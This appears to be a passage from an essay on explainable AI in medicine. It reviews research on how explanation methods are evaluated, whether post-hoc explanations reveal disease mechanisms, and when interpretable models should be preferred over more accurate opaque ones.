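Moshkovitz and colleagues think the problem starts earlier, when researchers develop methods before deciding what an explanation should achieve. Of the 617 papers they analysed, 77% proposed a new method, but few formally defined their aims and only 11% included a user study. The papers came from machine-learning conferences, so the figures do not describe all work on explanation. User studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction.

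Their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners suggests a similar gap. Twenty people wanted explanations to increase trust, 20 wanted to understand patterns in data and 18 wanted to debug a model. Only three mentioned complying with regulations. Four had tested their explanations with users, so most of those who wanted to increase trust had probably not measured whether it increased. Thirteen had trouble fitting explanations into their work. Even so, 15 said the methods had helped significantly and 11 said moderately. People who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues also note that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

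Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that deep learning could advance through trial and error, with theory following later, because it had a clear measure of progress in the accuracy of its predictions. Explanation has no comparable measure, so they want researchers to state whom an explanation is for, make a claim that an experiment could refute, and test it on the task those people actually do. For example, a map that highlights a breast lesion the radiologist has already seen may be correct without helping the radiologist decide what to do next.

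Rudin also co-wrote this paper, which favors interpretable models where they are feasible but acknowledges that nobody knows how to build interpretable versions of many modern systems, including large language models. Post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for these systems. This is a reason to study them, but it does not make their results reliable enough for a decision about a patient.

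### From the model to the disease

The 20 people who wanted to understand patterns in their data hoped to learn about more than the model. Oh and Jin argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation are not enough for this. The model's outputs can match what happens to patients, and the explanation can match the model, even if no one has checked how the disease produces its effects.

Suppose that sick patients lie differently from healthy ones during an X-ray at every hospital where researchers can test a model. One model detects the disease in the lungs and another detects the patient's position. Their validation results are identical, and testing at more hospitals will not distinguish them unless the pattern breaks there. A sick patient in the position typical of healthy ones would tell the models apart, but by assumption no such patient turns up. Researchers would have to create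 a test that separates position from disease, perhaps by editing an image or finding a ward that positions everyone the same way. That requires knowledge that neither the model nor its explanation provides.

This example also shows that validation alone can miss which features a model uses. Faithful explanations would show that one model used position and the other used the lungs, and a radiologist would know which to prefer. Medical knowledge is essential to that choice, as Oh and Jin insist, but without the explanations the radiologist would have nothing to apply it to.

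Even a model that was right about every possible patient might work differently from the disease. The two-finding alarm gives the same scores whether it has one hidden unit or two. If a disease combined the findings as the one-unit network does, the two-unit network would still predict it perfectly, but a faithful account of that network's steps would describe the wrong process. Researchers could build their causal assumptions into the model, but Oh and Jin reply that the knowledge would then come from the researchers.

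Oh and Jin accept that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis worth testing, provided that other evidence supports it. Their argument is about opaque models, but it also applies to readable ones. The asthma rule was readable, but it did not show that asthma protects people from pneumonia. London had already warned that readability might lead people to treat a model's associations as causes.

### Where the positions conflict

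Rudin and London disagree about what to do when an opaque model is more accurate. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required one. London thinks that preferring simpler models would harm patients. For ordinary records, developers can often find out whether an opaque model is more accurate by training both kinds. For breast images, Moffett and colleagues' figures leave this open. If a larger study confirmed the opaque network's lead, a hospital would still have to decide how many extra errors it would accept to get reasons that a radiologist can check.

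Researchers also disagree about whether doctors should see a post-hoc explanation of an individual patient's result. Ghassemi and colleagues expect little benefit from it, while Hatherley and colleagues expect some. Philosophy cannot settle this, and the trials so far suggest that the average benefit is small.

Other disagreements are largely about different users. Afroogh and colleagues criticize only explanations meant to give users justified trust, and accept that the same tools can help developers debug models. A developer can use an unreliable heat map because it only has to suggest an experiment, which the developer can run before anyone depends on the model. A doctor with a patient waiting usually can't run an experiment before deciding whether to rely on the model.

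The choice also depends on the field. A security team whose detector uses counts and log entries can train a readable model for comparison with little extra work. Engineers whose network steers from raw camera images may have no readable model to use instead, but they can change the scene in a simulator to see how the steering responds. A US lender cannot follow the advice to validate a model and leave individual decisions unexplained, because an applicant who is refused credit has a legal right to accurate reasons.
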